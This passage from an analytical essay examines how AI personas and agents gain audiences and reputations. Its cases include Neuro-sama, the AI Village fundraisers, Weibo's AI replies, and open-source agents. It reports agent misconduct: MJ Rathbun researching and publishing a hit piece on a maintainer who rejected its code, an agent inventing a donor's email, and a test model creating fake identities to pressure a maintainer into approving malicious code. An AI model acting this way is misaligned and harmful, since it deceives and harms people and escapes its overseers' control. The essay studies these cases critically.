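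The money went to Vedal's channel. Ye and colleagues give the price of a subscription as $4.99 a month, so 158,000 gifts would cost about $790,000, before Twitch's share and any discounts or lower regional prices. Spilled reports running costs of $1,000 to $7,000 a month. If Vedal received half of the $790,000, it would pay for more than four years of computing at the highest rate.

Horetski (2026), in *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer*, reported on 26 January that a human streamer, Jynxzi, had taken first place from the channel. Gift subscriptions from the wave of 23 December would have started to expire about three days earlier, so the fall was probably due more to expiring gifts than to a sudden loss of interest. By 6 February, the channel was fourth with 32,343 paid subscriptions, according to Murko (2026), in *Twitch subs leaderboard*.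 That is about a fifth of the January figure, but still four times the level before the subathon. The size of the fall is uncertain because Murko's count misses many automatic renewals, and another tally puts the channel's January peak at 343,215.

Human streamers' totals fell quickly too. Jynxzi had around 74,000 subscriptions in early January, according to Tubefilter, but 40,505 in Murko's count of 6 February, which put him second to a man who uses an animated avatar. The renewals that Murko misses may also explain part of that drop. Neuro-sama's short time at the top is therefore weak evidence that people tire of an AI sooner than of a person.

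The January surge counts against one of Ye and colleagues' conclusions. They describe Neuro-sama's income as unusually stable, because income from paid messages varied less from one broadcast to the next than it did for the two human streamers (a Gini coefficient of 0.24, against 0.35 and 0.41). But they chose broadcasts without special events, and 68% of paying fans in their survey said that they mostly paid on special occasions. The steady income in the study came from only 1.59% of the people who chatted.

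Neuro-sama's free following kept growing. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (2025) gives the character 845,000 followers on Twitch and 753,000 on YouTube. By late 2026, it had about 1.01 million on Twitch and 926,000 on YouTube, plus 1.13 million on the Chinese site Bilibili. Some people follow on more than one site, and many may no longer watch. But the channel is still active. In mid-November, The Daily Superchat's *Neuro-sama Plays Uno With Amalee, Geega and Matarakan* covered a broadcast with three guests, and a concert in Hollywood is due on 19 December 2026.

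### The AI Village's two charity drives

The AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, gives AI agents their own computers and lets the public watch them pursue a goal. In its two charity drives, the agents raised $1,984 in 2025 and $510 in 2026, although the later models were much more capable.

The first fundraising drive ran for about two hours a day over 30 days. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* credits most of the useful work to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. People could talk to the agents in a shared chat room. Some helped, for example by pointing out that an agent had made up the email address of a donor it was trying to thank. Others got the agents to watch cat videos or plan a trip to Warsaw.

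The agents also tried to divide up the social networks. OpenAI's o1 took Reddit, where many communities accept posts only from accounts with some karma, so it set out to earn karma by commenting before posting about the fundraiser. Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before o1 could post about it. The agent sought karma as a means of raising money, which was its assigned goal, so this is not evidence of a general tendency to seek influence.

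According to *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026), the agents raised less money in 2026 mainly because fewer people were excited to follow them, and followers had given most of the 2025 money. Excitement fell partly because the organisers had closed the chat to humans, and partly because AI agents were no longer a novelty.

| | 2025 drive | 2026 drive |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
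| Chat room | Open to human visitors | Agents only |
| Agent on Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with hundreds of followers | GPT-5.4, with barely ten |
| Promotion | Included Twitter, a press release and a forum post | Mostly aimed at other AI agents |
| Novelty | First fundraiser run by AI agents | Second fundraiser, when many people used agents at work |

Tekofsky's explanation is plausible, and it fits what Neuro-sama's fans said about the fun of interacting with an AI. Someone who has helped an agent fix its email presumably feels more involved in the fundraiser than someone who has only watched. But comparing the two drives can't test the explanation, because nearly everything differed between them. Different models ran the Twitter accounts, and Tekofsky observes that Claude Sonnet models have generally done well on social media while GPT models have done badly. The sums are also so small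 that a single $500 gift would have nearly doubled the 2026 total.

A fair test would run several fundraisers at once with the same models and open the chat in half of them. Tekofsky does not claim to have done this and compares the project to anthropology in a real village.

The agents' choice of audience in 2026 may have mattered as much as the closed chat. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents. An agent can write that much without reaching anyone who can donate.

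People did sometimes become attached to these agents. In November 2025, the organisers told the agents to start blogs and build an audience. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) describes a reader, Ophira, who wrote a memorial poem for two agents that were about to leave the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. If the account is right, people can feel strongly about an agent that has neither a large following nor a polished character. Through the blogs, readers could follow the agents' history, get replies to their comments and read a farewell.

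### When an influencer's AI answers

The clearest evidence on the effect of replies comes from Weibo, a Chinese social platform. In 2024 it began letting leading influencers switch on an AI agent that uses their accounts to reply to comments. Each reply has a visible "AI Agent" tag. Weibo's software selects which users get a reply and when, and the influencer does not approve the text. Unlike Neuro-sama, these influencers are human, and the AI only stands in for them.

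Yang Gao of the University of Illinois and three colleagues at the University of Virginia studied the feature in *When Influencers Delegate Replies*. They identified 225 influencers who had activated it that summer and compared commenters who received an AI reply with those who did not. Both groups' commenting had followed similar trends beforehand, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would get a reply. The AI replies therefore probably caused the difference that followed, although the researchers did not assign them at random.

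The average user in the data commented on 0.29 posts a day from an influencer. Getting an AI reply raised this by about 0.11, or one more post every nine days. Estimates from matched groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.16. The effect faded after about two weeks. It was stronger among loyal followers and weaker for influencers who advertised a lot. Replies worked better when they addressed the comment, sounded like the influencer and came reasonably soon.

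People probably did not think the influencer had written the replies. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 300 people a tagged example, and 83% believed an AI had written it with little or no help. Gao's explanation is that followers "still feel the human touch" (quoted in Levitt, 2026, *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*). That may be right, but the researchers counted comments and did not ask these users how they felt. The users may also have commented again to see what the AI would do next.

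The study shows that an AI reply is better than no reply, but not that it is as good as a reply from the influencer. On posts where the influencer had already answered someone personally, the additional effect of an AI reply was small and not statistically significant.

Scarcity also helped. The agents answered about 5% of comments, and the effect was weaker under posts with many AI replies. Gao told Levitt that an influencer whose AI answered everybody would look desperate. An AI could reply to every follower at almost no cost, but followers would then value each reply less.

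Novelty may explain part of the result. In early 2025, the researchers repeated the analysis with 91 influencers who had adopted the feature later. They compared 4,395 users who got a reply with 22,391 who didn't, and found an increase of only 0.016 posts a day, about a seventh of the earlier estimate. The later users may have commented less to begin with, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. People who got a second AI reply at least two weeks after their first still commented more afterwards, which suggests that novelty wasn't the only reason.

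In an earlier Weibo experiment, AI comments had a more limited effect. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes a bot called CommentRobot that commented publicly on ordinary users' posts. Other people became more likely to engage with those posts, but the users themselves did not post more overall. The two findings are compatible because commenting on a favourite influencer's post takes less effort than writing a post of one's own. CommentRobot also commented under its own identity, while the influencers' agents relied on followers' existing ties to the influencers.

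### Liking, trust and purchases

These results seem to conflict with research on disclosure, which generally finds that people trust a writer less once they know or suspect that an AI was involved. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) cites two such findings. In one, people were more suspicious of Airbnb hosts whose profiles they thought an AI had written. In the other, participants trusted the writer of an email less after learning that an AI had helped.

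Neither of those findings concerns an AI persona, and what was measured differs from the Weibo study. An Airbnb guest has to decide whether to sleep in a stranger's home, and a profile written by an AI is weaker evidence of what the host is like. A Weibo user who chats about carrot juice under an influencer's post risks nothing and doesn't need the reply to be sincere. The same "AI" label could therefore reduce trust in a host and still leave a fan happy to keep commenting.

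The comparison groups differ too. The Airbnb and email research compared AI text with text that people believed a person had written themselves. The Weibo study compared AI replies with no reply. An AI reply could easily be worse than a person's own but better than none, which would make it look harmful in the first kind of study and helpful in the second.

Liu and colleagues interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about eight imagined uses of an AI clone of themselves or a friend. Participants liked the convenience of the clones, but the clones also made them doubt whether others online were being authentic. The researchers did not measure how much trust anyone would lose, and people might react differently to a real clone over several months.

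Disclosure may be most damaging when an AI replaces someone the audience already knows. In September 2026, the streamer N3on announced that he had made his last broadcast "as a human being" and that an AI version of him would stream around the clock. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports a backlash in which people called him a sellout, and he then claimed that the stream wasn't AI. His fans had formed a tie with a person, and some evidently felt cheated. Neuro-sama has been openly artificial since its first broadcast, so its fans lose nothing when it is labeled as AI. One backlash can't establish a rule, but it suggests that a label's effect depends on what people believed before they saw it, which matters for the laws that now require such labels.

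People's general attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how they treat a particular persona. A Digiday article about creators who have begun using AI agents to answer their fans cites a finding that only 26% of consumers trusted organisations to use AI responsibly. A fan may distrust companies that use AI and still enjoy a reply from one of these agents, because enjoying it doesn't require relying on anyone.

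People who buy what an AI persona recommends don't necessarily trust it. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes research on how people accept generated influencers both as social actors and as technology, and how this affects what they buy. It notes that such an influencer can feel like someone the consumer knows, even though it has never used the product. A buyer who likes the character might order a cheap lipstick on its recommendation without believing its claims about how long the colour lasts. Sales would be better evidence of trust if the product were expensive or risky, or if buyers had no other information about it.

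Fans of Neuro-sama like the character a great deal but trust it rather little, in the sense of relying on it. They watch partly because nobody can predict what the character will say, which would be a bad quality in an adviser. Donors also know what they are buying and get it immediately, as a longer broadcast or a turn in the conversation. Fans rely mostly on Vedal, who has to keep the character running and recognisable and spend their money reasonably. By contrast, people who ask Grok to check a fact may feel no affection for the bot and still repeat a false answer because they trusted it.

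## How AI agents earn a reputation through work, and when it restrains them

Neuro-sama's fans can enjoy the character without relying on it, but a software project that accepts a stranger's code has to rely on that code, because a flaw or hidden malicious code can reach everyone who uses the program. Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose a change, usually through a "pull request" on the website GitHub. Maintainers, most of them volunteers, review the request and merge or reject the change. Merged changes appear on the contributor's public profile, so an AI agent can build a record of work there much as a human programmer does.

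### Kai Gritun's first two weeks

Kai Gritun's GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects, and 22 of those projects had accepted some of its code, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The projects it approached included Nx, a development tool, and a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare. Nothing on the profile identified Kai Gritun as an AI, but it introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent in an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the software security company Socket. It cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" and offered to work on PouchDB, starting small to prove its quality.

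Kai Gritun doesn't ask for payment in the part of the email that CSO Online quotes. But Kai Gritun advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw, the agent software behind much of Moltbook, so getting code accepted could impress customers as well as maintainers.

CSO Online reports 23 commits (accepted changes) in 22 projects, which leaves at most two for any single project, but the email claims six or more for OpenClaw alone. The claim may be false, or OpenClaw's maintainers may have added the changes under their own names, so a count of Kai Gritun's commits would miss them. The email is also the main evidence that Kai Gritun was autonomous. So many pull requests in two weeks suggest automation, but a person may have picked the projects, written the sales pitch or reviewed the code before it was submitted.

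### Useful code and reputation farming

*AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, written by Gooding for Socket, warned about the case and led to headlines about "reputation farming", which means keeping an account busy so that it looks trustworthy and the trust can later be turned into influence or money. Socket's main worry is a repeat of the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan spent years earning trust on that project, then slipped in a backdoor, which someone discovered by accident in 2024. If an agent can earn similar trust in weeks, such attacks will take much less effort.

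Socket concedes that Kai Gritun's changes improved the projects' code. Human reviewers had approved the changes, and nobody found anything malicious in them. By contrast, *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes older reputation farming that did nothing for the projects. Accounts approved pull requests that maintainers had merged more than a year before, which put a well-known project's name on the account's activity feed. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, had not seen these accounts go on to attack anyone.

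Many human programmers also contribute to open source partly to impress employers, and few people would call that reputation farming. A better reason to be suspicious of Kai Gritun is that it spread its work thinly, averaging about 1.1 pull requests per project. This added famous projects to its record but was a poor way to learn any one codebase. An instruction to look for easy fixes in important projects would produce the same pattern, though, so the spread doesn't reveal the operator's purpose.

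Kai Gritun contributed useful code, but each of the agent's 103 requests took up a volunteer's time, and most had not led to accepted code when CSO Online reported on them. Maintainers had little time to spare. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes full of AI-written security reports that lacked specific details. Kai Gritun's changes were evidently better than those reports, but a maintainer can't know that without reviewing them.

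The danger of a farmed reputation depends on what people stop checking because of it. A maintainer who reads every line of a small fix doesn't need to trust whoever sent it. The risk arises when a good record earns a contributor lighter reviews or the right to publish releases, and there is no sign that anyone gave Kai Gritun either. Socket sells protection against malicious code, so it has an interest in raising concern, but its point about speed holds even if this particular agent was harmless. Eugene Neelou, head of AI security at the company Wallarm, told CSO Online that projects should not ban AI contributors. He would rather they enforce rules about things a machine can check, such as where a change came from, than guess at a contributor's intentions.

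### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Another OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, tried to damage the reputation of a maintainer who rejected its code. In February 2026 it proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, according to The Shamblog, the blog of the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh. The improvement answered a request labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the pull request. Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* attributes the rejection to a policy requiring human contribution, so a record of good work would not have helped. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

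MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work, and says that most later messages were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not", since the rest contradicts it.

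The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let people intimidate it, as well as "Don't be an asshole". The operator could not say when the line about not standing down had appeared. The agent had permission to edit the file, so it may have written that line itself.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. His best evidence for autonomy is that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the account was active day and night. This shows that software was running, but the operator could have sent it a message at any point, and nobody outside has the logs. For the 5%, he cites an estimate that people were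 behind 54% of activity on Moltbook. The estimate appears to come from Li's timing study, which doesn't establish that figure. On the published evidence, 75% seems reasonable, though the odds depend heavily on whether one believes the anonymous operator.

Public anger had some effect. The operator told the agent to "act more professional", and the agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept running for six days after publishing the attack. The account then stopped. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the agent's machine, which made its internal files unrecoverable. The episode ruined the agent's reputation as MJ Rathbun, but the operator was never publicly identified.

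In an earlier post, The Shamblog contrasts this with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica. Its senior AI reporter used AI while covering the attack, and the published article contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments, and the site and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh argues that this kind of correction can't work on an agent that nobody can trace and anybody can copy.

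Agents can also fake the social pressure that a good reputation would bring. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve it.

### When cheating pays

Whether reputation restrains an agent depends partly on what it would lose by starting again. Suppose an agent earns a profit of 1,000 a month and has a monthly discount factor of 0.98, meaning that it values money a month from now at 98% of money today. If it stays honest, its income is worth

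1,000 + 980 + 960.4 + … = 1,000 / (1 − 0.98) = 50,000.

An agent could steal from a client once and come back under a new name. If the new identity is worth 10,000 and costs 2,000 to set up, the agent gains the stolen money plus 8,000. When staying honest is worth 50,000, cheating pays only if the agent can steal more than 42,000. If the new identity is worth 45,000, stealing anything above 7,000 is enough.

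The value of a new identity depends mostly on how quickly it can gain trust. The table below assumes that a new identity earns nothing for a while and then the full 1,000 a month.

| Months without income | Value of the fresh identity | Cheating pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9,900 | 42,100 |
| 24 | 30,800 | 21,200 |
| 5 | 45,200 | 6,800 |
| ½ | 49,500 | 2,500 |

Jia Tan needed years to earn enough trust for the XZ attack, which would put him in the upper half of the table. If two weeks of automated pull requests could restore an agent's full income, the agent would be in the bottom row, where most of the remaining deterrent is the 2,000 set-up cost. Kai Gritun's record was probably not yet good enough to earn a full income. Nobody is known to have hired it, and clients may want to see more than two weeks of work.

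### Making newcomers pay their dues

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) examined communities whose members can drop a bad name and return with a new one. They found that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established members treat them badly until they have proved themselves. They also proved that no other stable arrangement can sustain much more cooperation.

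In the example above, dues worth 35,000 would lower the value of a fresh identity from 45,000 to 10,000 and raise the threshold for cheating from 7,000 to 42,000. But honest newcomers pay the same 35,000, which is the social cost in the paper's title. A maintainer who ignores pull requests from all new accounts makes it harder for a dishonest agent to start again, but also turns away students and first-time volunteers.

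AI may change what counts as dues. A person who spends months fixing dull bugs makes a real sacrifice and has a reason not to waste it. An agent can do the same work in 95 projects at once for the price of the computing. If the work takes little effort or money, a record of it is weaker evidence that the contributor has something to lose, even when every fix is good. Communities that want dues to deter agents would have to require something that automation doesn't reduce, such as waiting time or money. Waiting would only partly work, because an operator can register fifty accounts today and let them age.

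### A model with two kinds of reputation

*Tempting the Agent* turns this comparison into a full economic model. An agent's reputation has two parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The level, *F*, is how well people rate the agent. The maturity, *M*, is how much evidence supports the rating, with recent evidence counting for more. Together they determine demand, *v*(*F*, *M*), the amount of business people entrust to the agent. Demand is zero if either part is zero, and a good rating attracts more business when a long record supports it.

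The paper's numerical examples calculate the business an agent attracts as *v* = √(*F* × *M*), where *F* is its rating and *M* is its maturity. An agent with a rating of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.04 attracts about 0.19 units of business, while one with the same rating and a maturity of 0.9 attracts 0.9. Kai Gritun would be close to the first agent, however good its code was.

In each period the agent either stays honest or cashes in. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of business and chooses an effort *q*, which costs *c*(*q*) now and improves its rating later. An agent that cashes in takes a share *θ* of the business entrusted to it, pays a cost *k* to start again, and begins the next period with a poorer reputation. The market may also require a deposit of *d* per unit of business, which a cheat forfeits. An honest agent keeps the deposit but loses *o*(*dv*) by having the money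 locked up. If *β* is the discount factor, cheating pays when

(*θ* − *d*)*v* − *k* + *βV*(restart) > *fv* − *o*(*dv*) + [*βV*(next) − *c*(*q*)]

where *V* is the most that an agent can earn from a given reputation onwards. The agent chooses its effort to make the part in square brackets as large as possible.

A better reputation raises both sides of this inequality. It brings in more future income, which the agent would lose by cheating, and it gives the agent access to more of other people's money. The researchers derive a simple rule for the limiting case in which reputation hardly changes from one period to the next: without deposits, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if *θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*), that is, if the agent can steal more from a unit of business than it would ever earn from it in fees.

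The paper's standard values are *θ* = 0.7 for the share an agent could steal and *f* = 0.06 for its fee. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent would earn 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 in fees from each unit over time. That is more than the 0.7 it could steal, so a better reputation gives it more reason to be honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would earn only 0.6 in fees, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive.

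Suppose the less patient agent must pay 0.05 to start again and then gets only 0.01 units of business from then on. With 0.4 units of business, it makes 0.240 by staying honest and about 0.235 by cheating. With a full unit, it makes 0.600 by staying honest and about 0.655 by cheating. So the agent stays honest when it is obscure but cheats when it is well known, even though it can never rebuild its old position.

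This is a problem for anyone who trusts an agent with more money because it has a high rating. A rating earned on small sums may be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the agent will handle large ones.

The model also implies that, other things being equal, an agent has more reason to cheat if it can keep its old name afterwards than if it must start afresh, because the old name retains part of its record. Public personas often keep their names. @grok still had about 8.5 million followers nine months after it praised Hitler, and Lobstar collected new donations after giving away all its tokens. Reputation restrains an agent less when new names are easy to get, and also when its audience forgives quickly or enjoys the scandal.

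These results come from equations and simulations, and the researchers have not yet fitted the model to data from a real market. The model also averages out the luck of individual reviews. It therefore helps identify which factors matter, but it doesn't predict when a particular agent will cheat.

### What a deposit adds

An agent that cheats can lose its deposit, and it can't recover that money by taking a new name. Suppose the agent in the last example must deposit 0.1 for each unit of business, and locking up this money costs it 3% of the deposit each period. With a full unit of business, the agent then makes 0.570 by staying honest and about 0.555 by cheating, so honesty is again more profitable.

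Locking up money in a deposit also makes each unit of business less profitable for an honest agent, which then has less reason to work hard for a better rating. The researchers prove that, for agents that always stay honest, a larger deposit never raises the best level of effort and may lower it. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

A larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for a very reputable agent if locking up money costs more per period than 1 − *β*. In the slow-changing case, this never leads an honest agent to cheat as long as the cost of the deposit stays below the fee. The researchers don't determine what happens when deposits are so large that honest work loses money, but they suggest that such deposits could backfire.

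Someone also has to decide when an agent has forfeited its deposit. That is fairly easy if the agent took payment and delivered nothing. It would be much harder for MJ Rathbun's blog post, or for a persona that endorses a coin that later collapses, because people would disagree about whether the agent had broken a rule. Deposits therefore suit paid jobs better than the looser trust that followers place in a persona.

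### The case that agents have nothing for reputation to hold on to

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue more broadly that reputation can't discipline language-model agents at all, because it depends on human traits that agents lack. A human being has one body, which remembers, suffers and can't be copied.

They find that agents differ in four ways. An agent consists of parts (a model, instructions, tools and a memory store) that someone can swap without changing the agent's name. Its character comes from text and can shift with a new prompt or even a long conversation. Its memory sits outside the model, where an operator can wipe it or an attacker can plant false entries. And anyone with the files can copy or replace the agent at almost no cost. The table shows which differences undermine each of the eight conditions the researchers think reputation needs.

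| Condition | What it requires | What undermines it in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The same actor stays behind the name | Swappable parts, cheap copies |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Swappable parts, cheap copies |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Shifting character, swappable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties meet again | Shifting character, swappable parts |
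| Observability | Others see the conduct or hear reliable reports | Shifting character, swappable parts |
| Memory | The agent and the community both keep the record | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing standing hurts | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Detachable memory, cheap copies |

The observability condition has a mathematical basis in a result by the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, which Hu and colleagues cite. Suppose helping a stranger costs *c* and gives the stranger a benefit *b*. Reputation can sustain helping only if the chance of knowing the stranger's reputation is greater than *c*/*b*. If help costs 2 and is worth 10, people must know the reputations of more than a fifth of the strangers they meet. An agent that behaves well when it detects a test and badly elsewhere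 would undermine this condition, because people would know its record and still be wrong about how it behaves.

The failures amount to what Hu and colleagues call a credibility trap, in which a good rating no longer indicates good conduct and can mislead. An operator can put a cheaper or more dangerous model behind a trusted name. Registries such as ERC-8004, which attach ratings to an agent's identity on a blockchain, don't prevent this. An agent can also quickly complete thousands of small jobs honestly and then cheat on a large one, much as Socket fears.

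They imagine punishing an agent with a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into its context that it has been punished for misconduct and the agent produces regretful sentences. When the context resets, the agent keeps no record of the punishment. They compare this to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have struggled for over a century to decide who is responsible when one state acts and another doesn't remember it. The researchers respond to the complaint that this trivialises a painful condition by saying that they are comparing the legal problem, not the suffering.

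Their alternative is to monitor agents and limit in advance what they can do. One proposal ties a name cryptographically to the agent's exact configuration, so that any change of model, prompt, tools or memory resets its reputation. That would stop an operator from giving a new model the reputation an old one earned. It would also erase the record of an honest operator who fixes a bug, and the researchers admit they have not settled how large a change should trigger a reset.

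### Testing the argument

Much of this argument is convincing for an anonymous agent that someone set up last week, but it is much weaker for a public persona with a known operator. Hu and colleagues consider the objection that companies also lack bodies yet care about their reputations. They answer that a company has people behind it, and when its reputation suffers, shareholders lose money and employees lose jobs. But Neuro-sama and @grok have people behind them too. If shareholders' losses are enough for reputation to restrain a company, an operator's losses should be enough for it to restrain a persona.

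The researchers accept this for services with an identifiable operator. They expect the link to weaken as agents hire other agents and people lose track of what agents do in their name, and to disappear for agents that pay for their own computing and answer to nobody. This forecast may prove right, but it doesn't show that reputation fails for personas that have an operator now.

An agent does not need to feel anything for reputation to restrain it. Hu and colleagues cite brain research in which social exclusion activates a region that also responds to physical pain. This helps explain why reputation works on people, but it does not rule out other mechanisms with the same effect. In *Tempting the Agent*, deterrence comes entirely from comparing two incomes, and an operator can make that comparison for the agent and act on it.

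Vedal did something like this when he tightened Neuro-sama's filters after its 2023 Twitch ban. The ban did not harm the model, but it kept Vedal from broadcasting for two weeks, and he made changes meant to last. However, the punishment came from the platform. The audience grew during the ban, so its reaction alone might have encouraged him to leave the filters loose.

An operator can also make up for an agent's poor memory. The lesson in the virtual jail disappears because nobody writes it down, but an operator can add it to the personality file, which the agent reads every time it wakes. Wilson and colleagues' experiment on Moltbook suggests that such files can change behaviour a lot. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, MJ Rathbun asked what an operator could do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". The operator could have required approval for each post or changed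 the model, and eventually switched the agent off.

Two of the researchers' complaints are also in tension. A model whose weights stay fixed can't learn from punishment, but for the same reason it is likely to behave next month roughly as it did last month. That makes its record more informative, as long as the operator doesn't change other parts of the system. The researchers make a related point about models that keep learning, which might remember a sanction but would also drift further from their record.

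A famous persona is hard to replace even though its software is easy to copy. Someone who copied Neuro-sama's model would not get its million or so Twitch followers. Vedal could bring many of them to a new character by announcing it, but an operator fleeing a scandal has to hide the connection and so can't use the old audience. A fresh identity is therefore worth little to that operator, as in the top row of the earlier table.

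Fame also increases what an operator could gain by cheating, so how well reputation restrains them depends partly on where the persona's income comes from. Neuro-sama earns money from viewers who may subscribe again next month, and a fraud would put years of that income at risk. The operator of a memecoin persona may expect attention to fade within months whatever they do, which leaves less future income to lose and makes a single profitable betrayal more tempting. By this reasoning, reputation should restrain the operator of a streaming persona more than the operator of a memecoin persona, even if their audiences are equally large. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing how personas with different sources of income behave.

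Reputation also gives an operator a reason to prevent harm, but not necessarily the ability. xAI had a great deal to lose, but @grok still called itself "MechaHitler". Hu and colleagues' point about shifting character applies here, because an operator who can't predict what an agent will do can't reliably protect its reputation.

MJ Rathbun fits this argument best. Its operator was anonymous, had no known income from the agent and had probably put little into building its name, so the operator had almost nothing to lose from public anger. Kai Gritun is a less clear case, because whoever ran it hoped to sell services and would lose customers after a scandal. But its name was two weeks old, and a customer who hired it to manage OpenClaw would probably have to give it access to their files and accounts. Those could be worth far more to a thief than the fee, and the customer would have only a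 short list of small code fixes to judge it by.

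## How undisclosed AI personas gather followings

Kai Gritun did not disclose on its GitHub profile that it was an AI, but it did in an email to a maintainer. Some operators never disclose this and present a generated character as a real person. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) calls this "actor distortion", because it misleads people about who is speaking even if every post is accurate. The paper doesn't count anonymity alone as deception unless the account also pretends to be somebody its operator is not.

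### From an invented person to a sale

An operator typically picks a character that a particular group will like, posts often, makes more of the kind of content that spreads, and then steers the audience towards a product or a political message.

| Step | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an identity | Draws the same face in every picture, or writes in a set voice | Pick the character and the target group, and open the account |
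| Posting | Generates images, video and text, which other software can publish | Write the prompts, and either approve each post or let them all through |
| Testing | Makes cheap variations | Watch the view counts and order more of what worked |
| Cashing in | Drafts sales messages or chats with subscribers | Decide what to sell or promote, and collect the money |

An AI persona can post without human help once someone has set it up. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes one that the researchers built for an experiment at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. They kept the prompts in a spreadsheet. GPT-4o wrote the text, an image service drew the same character each time, and a scheduling program published the results on seven platforms. The researchers estimate that €10 pays for hundreds of videos or thousands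 of images. But they bought the engagement for their test posts, so the experiment doesn't show that such a persona would attract real people.

Real people do respond to some of these characters. Watson (2026), in *An AI-generated influencer entered Alabama 'RushTok'*, reports that Olivia Moore, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, spent $100 on ChatGPT and a generator from MiniMax. She used them to create a fictional young woman going through sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama, a popular subject on TikTok. Thousands of viewers couldn't tell that the woman was fake, and some fans didn't care.

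### Jessica Foster's million followers

Jessica Foster was an invented US Army soldier who supported Donald Trump. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, says her Instagram account gained more than a million followers in four months. It dates her first video to Thanksgiving 2025, while Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* says the account launched on 14 December. Counting from either date, the account gained roughly 10,000 followers a day.

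Foster's operator built her following with little more than 50 posts, about three a week, so the choice of scenes probably mattered more than the number of posts. AI-generated images placed Foster beside Trump, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi, and showed her walking with Trump on the first day of the US strikes on Iran. Sam Gregory, who runs the video-advocacy group Witness, told the Post that the internet is full of beautiful women, real and unreal, but that one so close to power and the day's events has a different appeal. The first caption asked men who liked army girls to comment, and the posts collected more than 100,000 comments, around 2,000 each.

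The unknown operator linked the account to a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, describe pictures there that seemed to show a real woman with her face hidden, and OnlyFans told them the page belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified. A week later, the Post reported that OnlyFans had removed the page for breaking its rule that creators must be verified human adults. Both statements could be true if a real woman passed the check and OnlyFans later objected to the generated face. In that case, a person posed for at least some of the pictures sold to the audience that AI had attracted.

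Foster's operator then moved to Fanvue, a competitor that allows AI models and labels them. The profile there still asked subscribers to be patient about replies "since i am not a robot". Outsiders don't know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the replies.

Aitana López, whose Instagram profile calls her a "virtual soul", had 391,000 followers in June 2026 after about three years, according to Kandangwa (2026), in *These 5 ‘influencers’ are taking over social media*. Comparing her with Foster can't show how much hiding the AI helped Foster grow, because Foster also offered war news, celebrities and the promise of sexual pictures. People also don't always notice a disclosure. The founder of López's agency says a well-known actor asked López out, apparently believing she was real, though the agency profits from such stories.

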